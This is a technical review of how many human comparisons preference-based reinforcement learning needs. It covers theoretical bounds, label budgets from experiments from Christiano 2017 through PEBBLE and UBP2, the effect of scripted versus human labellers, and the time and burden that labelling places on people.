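In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) studied an agent that runs two policies in each round and receives one binary answer comparing the two trajectories. They assume Bradley–Terry answers and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of the whole trajectory. The total reward lost over T rounds, compared with always using the best policy, grows like √T. The average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Every round requires an answer, including those in which the agent is still learning how the environment works.

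*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two jobs. The agent first explores without any answers and collects pairs of trajectories that differ in as many features as possible. People then judge all the pairs in one batch. The paper compares the number of answers under the earlier method and its own, leaving out the effect of trajectory length:

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|\,d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

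Here |S| is the number of situations, |A| is the number of actions and κ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. The second expression doesn't depend on the size of the environment, because people no longer have to answer questions while the agent learns what its actions do. The agent still needs as many trajectories as before.

The reduction in the number of answers depends on κ, which is one divided by the slope of the curve at r, the largest possible gap between two totals. This equals 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ. In an environment with 100 situations, 4 actions and 10 features, the separation reduces the number of answers by a factor of about 155 if r is 1 (κ = 5.1), but by only 15% if r is 5 (κ = 150).

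When two trajectories differ greatly in total reward, people almost always pick the better one, so their answers barely show how much better it is. Total reward often grows with trajectory length, and the bound then grows exponentially with length. The full bound also contains the fifth power of the number of steps, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32 even if κ stays the same.

The paper's remedy is to ask people to compare two actions in the same situation by how well things could still turn out after each. The exponential term then depends on how much reward one wrong action can lose, which is usually much less than the total reward. But people then have to judge consequences they haven't seen.

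Wang and colleagues cover reward functions that need not be weighted sums of features. They measure the richness of the set of candidate functions by its eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, some pair of candidates nearly agrees on all the earlier ones but disagrees on that one. For weighted sums of d features, the eluder dimension is about d.

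The procedure compares each trajectory whose reward is uncertain with one fixed trajectory many times, and converts the share of wins into an estimate of the reward gap. The number of answers grows with the square of the eluder dimension and with 1/(αg)², where α is the smallest slope of the answer curve and g is the reward error that the agent's learning algorithm can tolerate. In a small environment with H steps per trajectory, g is about ε/H, so the number of answers grows at least as fast as H². A flat answer curve has a small α, which raises the number further, just as a large κ does.

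The agent needs exactly as many steps as the same algorithm would with a known reward function. But this guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates and the shape of the answer curve is known. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, or if people never err, comparisons can fail to determine the best policy.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a bound of about H·D²/Δ² answers, which doesn't grow as the required precision becomes finer. Here D measures the richness of the candidates, and Δ is how far the person's accuracy stays above 50%. A person who is right at least 80% of the time has a Δ of 0.3. But these answers label a single action in a single situation as good or bad, and every true reward is either 0 or 1, so the learner has nothing left to refine once it has sorted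 the actions correctly. With clip comparisons, near-ties bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 50%, so the bound doesn't apply to them in general.

In a small simulation with Δ = 0.05, Kong and Yang needed about 150 answers and 2,000 environment steps to get within 0.01 of the best policy. Their formula, without its constants, gives at least 400 answers even if H and D are both 1. The simulation supports the claim that learning can take far fewer answers than steps, and it also shows how loose the bound is.

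Other work tries to make such methods practical to run. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) draws random reward models and requests an answer only when they disagree enough about a pair. It achieves a near-optimal trade-off between the reward lost during learning and the number of answers. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) analyses policy gradient methods, the family that Christiano and colleagues used, and offers a theoretical explanation of why a little human feedback can be enough. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses existing reinforcement learning algorithms as components, but describes choosing informative questions with a reasonable amount of computation as an open challenge.

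### The claim that binary labels cost 24 times as much

Mohsin, Umer and Fox's *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a much stronger claim against binary labels. They train language models on mathematics problems. A model writes K = 8 solutions to each problem, and an AI judge scores each one between 0 and 1. They argue that for N problems, a learner needs on the order of NK² log K binary comparisons of random pairs of solutions, but only about NK scores. The ratio is K log K, which is 24 for eight solutions.

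Their proof begins with the counting argument. Eight solutions can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so ranking them takes at least 16 comparisons, and a good sorting method needs no more than that. The proof then requires the learner to see each of the 28 possible pairs at least once, while drawing pairs at random with repeats allowed. This takes 110 draws on average, because most of the later draws repeat pairs already seen.

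The result depends on this way of drawing pairs. To rank the solutions exactly, a learner must compare the seven pairs of neighbours in the true ranking, out of 28 possible pairs, because no other comparison settles their order. Finding those seven by random draws takes 73 draws on average, so the claimed rate of growth holds for exact rankings. But a learner that avoids repeats needs at most 28 comparisons. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing pairs in sequence reduces the number to about K log K, but object that labels often arrive in batches, too late to guide the next question. That objection doesn't apply to asking about each of the 28 pairs once, because they can all be sent in one batch.

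Binary labels then require 3.5 times as many answers as the eight scores, or twice as many if a sorting method chooses the pairs. Finding only the best of the eight takes seven comparisons in a knockout tournament, one fewer than scoring them all.

The proof also requires a full ranking for every problem, although the stated aim is a reward function that is close to the best on average. A reward model can apply what it learns from one problem to another, so it doesn't need to learn every ranking separately. The theorem also assumes exact numerical scores, which people can't supply.

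The experiment didn't test the factor of 24. It used 5,830 pairs of solutions instead of all 12,600, a reduction by a factor of 2.16. The AI judge's scores had already determined which solution in each pair was better, so the experiment didn't measure how many binary answers a learner would need without those scores.

### Why these bounds don't predict the number for a neural network

The ten-feature example works because someone has already chosen the features. A neural network has to learn its features from the clips, so there is no obvious value of d to put into the formulas.

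The number of adjustable parameters is a poor substitute for d. Kadıoğlu and colleagues mention a network with 5.9 million parameters that learned from comparisons among only 80 images, which make 3,160 different pairs. On test images its AUC was 0.92, meaning it ranked a positive case above a negative one 92% of the time. With the network's parameter count as d, the formula for error-free random pairs would call for 118 million answers at ε = 0.05.

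The eluder dimension doesn't solve this problem. Kong and Yang's list of classes for which it is bounded includes linear functions, generalised linear functions and polynomials of limited degree, but not deep networks. Even where the dimension is known, an upper bound shows only how many answers are certain to be enough under its assumptions. The simulation with 150 answers needed far fewer than the bound.

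The true number can also be higher than a formula suggests. The formulas for weighted sums assume that some choice of weights reproduces the person's preferences exactly. If the features leave out something the person cares about, such as whether a robot's landing looks controlled, more answers improve the weights on the existing features but don't add the missing one. The estimates for random pairs assume that future pairs resemble the ones people judged, which isn't true while the agent's behaviour is still changing.

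## How many comparisons experiments have used

Theory can't predict how many answers a neural network needs, so anyone planning to collect them has to start from the numbers used in past experiments. The counts in the table below range from 50 to 50,000 for a single task.

The earliest comparison budgets come from Christiano and colleagues (2017). *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of a person playing. Lee and colleagues published the PEBBLE method in 2021, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) then tested it with scripted labellers that make mistakes. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh) reduced the number of new labels by first training the reward model on other tasks. The most recent budgets come from *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents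 a method that plans its exploration.

| Task | Year | Labels | Labeller | Clip length | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 2017 | 700 | Contractors | 1.5 s | Nearly matched training on the true reward | Christiano and colleagues |
| Seven Atari games | 2017 | 5,500 | Contractors | 1.7 s | Mixed | Christiano and colleagues |
| Hopper backflip | 2017 | 900 | The researchers | 1.5 s | Repeated flips, landing upright | Christiano and colleagues |
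| Cheetah moving on one leg | 2017 | 800 | The researchers | 1.5 s | Learned | Christiano and colleagues |
| Staying level with other cars in Enduro | 2017 | 1,300 | The researchers | 1.7 s | Learned, with lapses when the background changed | Christiano and colleagues |
| Nine Atari games, with demonstrations | 2018 | 1,133 to 6,800 | Script | 1.7 s | Beat imitation in seven games with about 1,000 labels | Ibarz and colleagues |
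| The same nine games | 2018 | 3,400 or 6,800 | Contractors | 1.7 s | Similar to scripted labels in most games, clearly worse in three | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Running or walking, three simulated robots | 2021 | 400 to 1,400 | Script | 50 steps | Matched the true reward with 1,400 | Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE |
| Hopper backflip | 2021 | 50 | The researchers | 1 s | Flipped, judged on video | Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE |
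| Four robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door | 2021 | 2,500 to 10,000 | Script | 10 steps | Matched the true reward | Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE |
| Opening a drawer; Sweep Into | 2021 | 25,000 or 50,000 | Script | 10 steps | Matched the true reward | Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE |
| Walking, two simulated robots | 2021 | 500 to 2,000 | Scripts, some with errors | 50 steps | Fairly good with correct labels, often poor with wrong ones | Lee and colleagues, B-Pref |
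| Pressing a button; Sweep Into | 2021 | 10,000 or 20,000 | Scripts, some with errors | 25 steps | As in the row above | Lee and colleagues, B-Pref |
| Closing a window with a robot arm | 2022 | 64 | One expert user | 25 steps | Beat PEBBLE, after 1.5 million scripted labels on other tasks | Hejna and Sadigh |
| Ten robot-arm tasks | 2026 | 500 to 10,000 | Script | 10 steps | 30% to 98% success, averaged over training | Nabail and colleagues |

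### How to read the table

Each count is for one task and one training run. Atari took 5,500 labels per game, or 38,500 for all seven games. People supplied at most 6,800 labels for any task in the table, and a program supplied the labels for every larger count.

The researchers set these counts as budgets, and few looked for the smallest number that would work. When Hejna and Sadigh halved their budgets, the results were nearly the same on three of their six robot-arm tasks. Each count therefore shows only whether that many comparisons were enough for one method on one task.

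The number of steps a label covers depends on clip length. In PEBBLE, each label for walking is a comparison of two 50-step clips, so the 1,400 labels cover at most 140,000 steps. Each label for a robot arm is a comparison of two 10-step clips, so the 25,000 labels cover at most 500,000 steps. The robot arm therefore used about 18 times as many labels as walking, but the maximum number of steps covered was only about 3.6 times as large.

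The results also aren't all measured the same way. Some compare the agent with one trained on the true reward, the robot-arm results usually give the share of successful attempts, and the backflips have no score.

### The first counts, on robots and Atari games

The 700 labels for simulated robots in 2017 were enough for agents to come close to the true reward on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. These tasks suit the method because their reward functions are simple formulas in distances, positions and velocities, and because Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces, since a viewer can't see them in a clip. A task that depends on something invisible, or on a more complicated rule, could need many more answers.

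The Atari games were harder. With scripted labels, agents needed only 3,300 labels to match or nearly match the agent trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q*bert, they approached its performance more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never matched it. On most games, the 5,500 labels from contractors gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from scripted labels. On Q*bert, the agent trained on contractors' labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

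Ibarz and colleagues used the same kind of clip but first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, who recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or between 12 and 84 minutes of play. The agent then improved through comparisons. The team used 6,800 labels in the full experiment and repeated it with a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. But in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Points are rare in both games, so an agent that starts from random play almost never scores. Most of the pairs of clips given to the scripted labeller therefore show nothing happening, and most of its answers are ties. More such labels don't help until the agent reaches something worth comparing. In Q*bert, 1,133 labels with demonstrations did better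 than 6,800 without them.

Even with the full budget of comparisons, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored lower in seven of nine games than agents that had the same demonstrations and the true reward. In Seaquest, the comparison-trained agents scored 500 and the true-reward agents scored 12,400. The comparison-trained agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, partly because the extra shooting time it gained by staying down outweighed the small penalty for ending a game.

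The same number of labels can also give very different results with a different learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues had used a policy gradient method on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates the value of each possible action. Their comparison of the two, without demonstrations, includes these scores:

- In Enduro, DQN scored 1,600 with 6,800 labels, while the policy gradient method scored 0 with 5,500.
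- In BeamRider, DQN scored 3,000 and the policy gradient method 10,000, with the same two budgets.
- In Q*bert, DQN scored 7,800 with 3,400 labels but only 5,800 with 6,800.

The Enduro agent failed because it rarely passed a car by chance, and no reward function, learned or true, helps an agent that never finds the rewarded behaviour. On Q*bert, doubling the labels went with a lower score, so small differences in label counts are not good evidence of differences in how many labels are needed.

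### How PEBBLE works

The 2017 method wastes some of the first human answers. An untrained agent moves at random, so the first clips look alike and are hard to judge. The method also uses learning algorithms that discard experience after each update, so the agent needs a lot of new experience to benefit from each improvement in the reward model. Lee and colleagues addressed both problems.

Before anyone answers a question, PEBBLE lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen:

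$$r^{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here s is the current situation, written as a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is its k-th nearest neighbour among all the stored situations. The reward is 0.69 if that neighbour is at a distance of 2, and −2.3 if it is at a distance of 0.1, which means the agent has already been in similar situations. The agent needs no labels to maximise this reward, and doing so leads it to try many kinds of movement, so the first clips that a person sees differ in ways worth judging.

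PEBBLE then trains the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores every step and learns from the stored steps repeatedly. The agent therefore needs fewer new steps, but each stored step comes with the reward that the reward model gave it at the time. If an early reward model gave 0.8 to a robot that falls forward, and later answers lowered this to 0.1, the agent would still be learning from thousands of old falls marked 0.8. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes.

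On the two-legged Walker and on Cheetah, with a limit of 1,400 comparisons, the software collects 140 every 20,000 steps, so it reaches the limit in ten sessions. By default, it picks pairs in which the reward model gives each option close to a 50% chance of being preferred.

With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all three running and walking tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy gradient algorithm, PPO, and gave it up to 2,100 labels, but it still fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. On the four-legged Quadruped, recalculating the stored rewards improved PEBBLE's results considerably, and exploration improved them further. The exploration phase also improved the rebuilt 2017 method on Walker and Quadruped, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

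### Why the backflip went from 900 answers to 50

Lee and colleagues used 50 answers, one-eighteenth of the 900 used four years earlier. Only some of that reduction can be progress in feedback complexity.

In tests on running and walking, PEBBLE succeeded with 1,400 labels where the method it replaced fell short with 2,100. This shows that PEBBLE needs fewer labels, but it doesn't support a factor of 18. Neither team reported backflip runs with different numbers of labels, so the older method may have needed far fewer than the 900 it used for that task.

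The standard of success also differs. Christiano and colleagues describe a robot that can consistently flip, land upright and flip again. Lee and colleagues show a robot performing a backflip. Without a score, there's no way to tell whether the second robot flips as well as the first. The PEBBLE experiments show the difference a standard makes. Walker learned to walk naturally on both legs from 200 human answers, but the researchers allowed up to 1,400 scripted labels when the goal was to match the true reward's score.

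In both experiments, the researchers gave the answers themselves. They knew exactly which movement they wanted and how the reward model would use each answer, and they could judge more consistently than a group of contractors can. Both numbers are therefore poor guides to what an ordinary labeller would need, though this doesn't explain the difference between them. Fifty answers carry at most 50 bits of information, which can be enough if a simple rule, such as rewarding backward rotation, captures most of what the researchers want, but many tasks have no such rule.

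### Why robot arms needed tens of thousands

PEBBLE's budgets are very different on Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues allowed 2,500 to 10,000 labels for the easier tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. They allowed 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for Sweep Into. Hejna and Sadigh cite 25,000 for the drawer and up to 50,000 for the hardest tasks, and say it is implausible that any person could answer so many queries. When they reran PEBBLE for comparison, they gave it 20,000 labels for the drawer and 50,000 for Sweep Into. A script supplied all the labels in both sets of experiments.

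These tasks need many comparisons for several reasons. Many have stages, and people can't judge how an arm moves a block until it has learned to grasp it, so early labels provide little information about the later stages. Lee and colleagues also changed the starting and goal positions between episodes, so the reward model had to learn what counts as progress across many layouts. The clips were also only 10 steps long. Hejna and Sadigh found that using 25-step clips and updating the rewards more often improved both PEBBLE and their own method.

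PEBBLE's exploration phase also helps less with robot arms. According to Hejna and Sadigh, a walking robot can cover much of what is possible by moving around, while an arm has to reach a particular object and do something to it. They left the phase out of their experiments because it made little difference for arms.

The 50 answers used for a backflip are therefore a poor starting estimate for a robot-arm task. The 25,000 used for a drawer aren't a fixed requirement either, since later methods have worked with fewer.

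### Labels from people and labels from a script

Most of the counts in the table come from scripted labellers, because a script answers instantly and researchers can use the known reward function to measure the result. A basic script never makes mistakes, so its counts need adjusting before anyone applies them to people.

In the most direct measurement, on robot tasks in 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. At those rates, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 scripted ones, and a task that takes 1,400 scripted labels would take about 1,400 to 2,800 human labels. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often gave results comparable to those from 3,300 scripted labels, or 40% fewer.

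Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors sometimes made errors and disagreed with each other. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels in a few stages of the agent's training. Better scheduling could spread the labels more evenly without adding any.

Human answers can also work better than scripted answers. With the Ant robot, contractors were told to prioritise standing upright, and the agent learned faster from their answers than from the scripted ones. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but its simple formula was less useful than human judgement. In Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it had passed one.

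The same habit can do harm. Ibarz and colleagues found human labels better than scripted ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. These labellers were teaching a different goal from the one the researchers measured, so more of the same labels would teach the labellers' goal more accurately.

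Ordinary labeling mistakes also matter. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% in their human labels. When they added errors at those rates to scripted labels, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. In a small test by Hejna and Sadigh, four people each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a hidden target. The method stopped working well when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

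Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to study such errors systematically. It provides a perfect scripted labeller and five altered versions, each with one human weakness or habit:

- One version flips 10% of its answers at random.
- Another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so most of its errors are on near-ties.
- A short-sighted version multiplies the weight of a step by 0.9 for each step that follows it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last seven carry just over half the total weight.
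- Another skips a pair if both clips are poor.
- The last answers "equal" if the difference between the clips is small.

The limits for "poor" and "small" rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, an average 50-step clip totals 25, and B-Pref sets the limit at a tenth of that, or 2.5.

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method with each labeller on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, even if the labeller skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly when the labeller gave wrong answers. On Quadruped, skipping and ties gave better results than the perfect labeller, probably because the perfect labeller must choose between clips that barely differ, so the reward model learns from distinctions that don't matter.

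The 10% error rate in B-Pref is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues measured in people, so it isn't an extreme test. Errors at that rate nearly halve the information in each answer, so a learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers. That is close to the factor of two in the worst of the 2017 results, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The poor results with the Bradley–Terry labeller are more surprising, because its errors have exactly the form that the reward model assumes. Even with the right model of errors, a learner still needs more labels to average them out.

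Lee and colleagues also tried to protect against wrong answers by replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, similar to the 10% allowance for random answers in the 2017 method. On Walker, with 500 labels and a 10% error rate, this helped only marginally.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with the Atari experiments, where the same error rates did little damage in most games. The Atari agents may have coped better because they had more labels (up to 6,800, against at most 2,000 for the walking robots) or because they also had demonstrations. A team that plans from a scripted count can allow for twice as many human answers, but should measure its labellers' error rate early, because some tasks are much more sensitive to errors than others.

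### The budgets of 2026

Papers that compare new methods on Meta-World now use much smaller budgets than PEBBLE did. Nabail and colleagues take theirs from what they describe as common practice in the literature:

| Robot-arm task | Scripted labels | Success with UBP2, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 500 | 98% |
| Closing a window | 500 | 93% |
| Pressing a handle | 1,000 | 93% |
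| Pressing a coffee machine's button | 1,000 | 86% |
| Opening a tap | 2,000 | 90% |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 71% |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 36% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 78% |
| Hammering | 10,000 | 30% |

Experiments on opening a drawer now use 5,000 labels, a fifth of the 25,000 used in 2021. Some of that reduction comes from better methods. In UBP2, the agent learns to predict what its actions will do and plans towards behaviour for which the predicted reward or the uncertainty of its models is high. With 5,000 labels on the drawer task, UBP2 averaged 78% over training, while two methods from 2022 averaged 36% and 38%.

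The smaller budgets also had a different purpose. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE enough labels to match the true reward, whereas a budget for comparing methods has to be small enough to separate good methods from weak ones. The best method in such a comparison may still not solve the task. On hammering, the best method averaged 30% even with 10,000 labels. These averages include early training, when every agent fails, so they understate how well the finished agents perform. Even so, they don't show that 5,000 labels are enough for Sweep Into or 10,000 for hammering.

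An error-free script produced all the labels in these experiments. Some other recent work uses even fewer labels by training on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour; Gao and colleagues, for example, ran tests with 100 or 200.

### What the counts leave out

None of the counts includes the labels that researchers used to find settings that worked. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned every method separately for each task. For the rebuilt 2017 method on robot arms, they chose among four intervals between question sessions and five session sizes, or 20 combinations. Trying each combination once with 10,000 labels would take 200,000 answers. A script can supply that many using only computing time, but no team could ask people for so many. Settings sometimes carry over between tasks. Christiano and colleagues taught the backflip with the settings from their benchmark tasks, so a new team can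 tune on a task with a known reward function and save its human answers for the real one.

Researchers also repeat scripted experiments and report averages. The PEBBLE results are averages of ten runs, so a budget of 1,400 answers per run means 14,000 in total. A project with human labellers may be able to afford only one run, which could be a bad one. When Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned rewards, they had only one human-labelled run per game.

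Not every answer in a count trains the reward model. "Can't tell" answers don't, and Hejna and Sadigh include skipped questions in their budgets, so their 64 answers for closing a window contain fewer than 64 usable labels if the user skipped any. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels for training, so by the end the reward model no longer used the first 2,500 of the 5,500. Ibarz and colleagues set aside about 37% of their 6,800 labels to check for memorisation, which left roughly 4,300 to train the reward model.

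Other counts omit data that did train the reward function. In some of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues paired each of the first clips with a clip from the demonstrations and had the software mark the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels to the full budget that no person had to provide. Whether those labels helped depended on how well the demonstrator played. They improved results in games that are hard to explore but worsened them in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

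The smallest robot-arm count, 64 answers, omits the most. Before Hejna and Sadigh asked a person to compare clips of an arm closing a window, they trained the reward model on ten other tasks. Each task had 25 variations, and each variation had 6,000 scripted comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million. These comparisons took no human time because the ten tasks already had reward functions. A team without such a collection of related tasks can't expect to manage with 64 answers.

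## What the comparisons cost the people who make them

The human time that labeling takes is the number of labels multiplied by the time per answer. The time per answer varied about fifteenfold across four studies, so 1,400 labels can take anywhere from an hour to two full working days.

### From labels to hours

The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, but their clips lasted only a second or two. The team's estimate of five hours for 5,000 labels works out at 3.6 seconds each. In *FARPLS*, a study of software for labelling robot videos, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of up to 8 seconds in which a robot arm moved a can between two tables. With an ordinary two-video screen, people took an average of 1,350 seconds to compare 115 pairs, or about 12 seconds per pair. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar,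 Ding and Gao (2026) asked adults with paralysis to compare videos of a kitchen robot, which took about 44 seconds per pair. People choosing between still images took only 2.8 seconds in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025).

| What people compared | Seconds per answer | 1,400 labels | 25,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
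| Still images | 2.8 | 1.1 hours | 19 hours |
| Clips of one to two seconds | 4 | 1.6 hours | 28 hours |
| Videos of a robot arm, up to 8 seconds | 12 | 4.6 hours | 82 hours |
| Videos of a kitchen robot, judged by people with paralysis | 44 | 17 hours | 306 hours |

The label counts are PEBBLE's budgets for walking robots and for opening a drawer. In the original experiments, a script supplied the labels. If a person took 4 seconds per label and earned the US minimum wage, 25,000 labels would take about 28 hours and cost about 200 dollars. Hejna and Sadigh called such numbers implausible for a person. The obstacle was patience more than money, since the person would have to choose between clips for three and a half working days without a break.

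If an expert charges 100 dollars an hour, the same 28 hours cost 2,800 dollars. Sometimes paying more would not help, because only one person can give the answers or there is no time to wait for them. Chen and colleagues give the example of brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body. The patient may be under anaesthesia while the clinician chooses between treatment plans.

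People are also paid for more time than they spend answering. Sessions in the study by Lyu and colleagues lasted 90 to 120 minutes, and labelling took 22 to 31 minutes of that on average, depending on the software. The rest went on instructions, loading, a questionnaire and an interview. A real project could drop the interview but would still need to explain the task and load the videos.

In the 2017 loop, the work is also spread out over training. Christiano and colleagues scheduled the comparisons so that the rate fell by about half each time the number of training steps doubled. An Atari run took about a day, so somebody had to be available for hours near the end with little to do.

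Asking fewer questions about longer stretches of behaviour doesn't necessarily save time. Akrour and colleagues needed only a couple of dozen answers, but each was about a whole trajectory. Christiano and colleagues say they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier line of work in less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long on average.

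### Ten people with paralysis and 153 pairs

The slowest time in the table comes from people who might one day rely on a robot's help. Shankar and colleagues recruited ten adults, aged 45 on average, with partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Their average score for physical independence in daily life was 48 out of 91. They watched recordings of a wheeled, one-armed robot fetching things in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to learn three preferences: how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify the user and how far away it should stay.

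Every participant tried three ways of giving these preferences, in an order that varied by person. Filling in a questionnaire, where they chose a level for each setting in seven parts of the task, took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Commenting freely, by speech or text, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The comments ran from 4 to 226 words.

The third way was to compare pairs of robot settings, and covering every pair required 153 comparisons. People had completed 41, give or take 2, when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, all 153 would have taken almost two hours. The small spread suggests that the pace depended more on the length of the videos than on people's physical abilities.

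Participants also rated each method on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire from 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Lower scores mean less burden, with the performance scale reversed to match. Participants rated comparisons as more burdensome than free comments on every scale.

Free comments also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance, even though they took two minutes longer. They scored slightly worse on average for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one of the ten participants, who gave the comments straight after the comparisons and was still exhausted. Without that person, free comments scored better on both measures too.

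The study is good evidence against asking these people about every pair. It is weaker evidence against comparisons in general, because asking about every pair is the most time-consuming way to use them. Eighteen options make 153 pairs, but the theoretical minimum for putting them in order is 53 comparisons. At the participants' pace, 53 comparisons would take about 39 minutes, which is about a third of the time needed for all 153 but still several times longer than either alternative.

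Shankar and colleagues asked about every pair to avoid assuming that preferences are consistent. Their example is a person who likes fast robots and silent robots but hates a fast, silent one, which might startle them. Those preferences can be consistent, though, because a ranking of whole combinations can put "fast and silent" last. The researchers also write that methods which pick the most informative pairs still require too much interaction, but they didn't test one.

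The study also does not show which method led to the best robot behaviour, because nobody finished the comparisons. The questionnaire was the quickest method, but somebody has to write a new one for every robot and task.

### What people dislike about comparing clips

Comparing clips requires watching two, instead of the one needed for a rating. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons studied 144 people, half of whom taught a simulated spacecraft to land on the moon. These 72 people tried choosing the better of two videos, rating one video with a thumbs up or down, flying the craft themselves, and marking the best part of a video. Choosing between two videos took longer than rating one or flying the craft, and it left people less confident in their answers than either did. It also felt harder than rating one. Marking the best part took the longest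 and felt the hardest.

This qualifies the earlier finding by Shah and colleagues that comparing is quicker than scoring. To score, their participants had to come up with a number, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down requires neither a number nor a second video. Still, people in the landing task ranked comparing second of the four methods, behind flying and ahead of the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so they didn't simply prefer whatever took the least effort.

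Watching is more frustrating when the clips hardly differ. Bıyık and colleagues show that volume removal, a popular way of choosing questions automatically, produces pairs that people can barely tell apart. In a first, smaller study by Lyu and colleagues, participants also struggled with similar pairs before they had decided what they were looking for, and wanted to start with pairs that clearly differed.

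In that study, 12 people judged 36 pairs each, which took 15 minutes on average, and one of them called it "incredibly tedious". In the main study, with 42 people, those with the ordinary screen rated the work 4.95 out of 7 for boredom but 3.28 for mental challenge. Comparing clips is fairly easy but quite dull, so a questionnaire that covers only difficulty can lead researchers to underestimate the burden.

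People also have no say over what they compare. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) studied control by having 24 people use paper shapes to teach a robot, Simon, simple concepts such as "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. In one session Simon only listened. In the others it asked for particular examples after every label, only when it judged the teacher's examples unhelpful, or only when the teacher invited a question.

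People felt less in control when the robot constantly asked questions, and some felt they had only a minor role. Yet they enjoyed all three kinds of questioning more than teaching a robot that asked nothing. Questions also improved their teaching. Without them, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. When the researchers made people choose between the two less insistent versions, two thirds preferred to decide when the robot could ask.

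Practice or an easier concept could explain part of the teachers' preference for questions, because everyone began with the silent session and each session used a different concept. People who compare clips have less control than any of these teachers, who could build their own examples and ignore Simon's requests.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of how people work with learning systems, adds that Simon's stream of questions made some participants "turn their brain off". It reports similar findings for a film recommendation system. It criticizes many algorithms for treating the person as an oracle, the field's term for a source that answers every question on request, but people get annoyed and lose track of what they are teaching.

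People also get irritated when they can't tell whether their answers are helping. Many people in the smaller study by Lyu and colleagues kept asking how many pairs were left, and some wanted to know whether the robot was improving. A lack of feedback can also waste answers. When Simon asked questions, teachers underestimated what it had learned and kept teaching after it had finished learning, so the questions didn't shorten the sessions. When it stayed silent, they overestimated what it had learned, which risks stopping too soon. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a robot arm that tries to avoid this problem by choosing questions that also show what it has learned so far.

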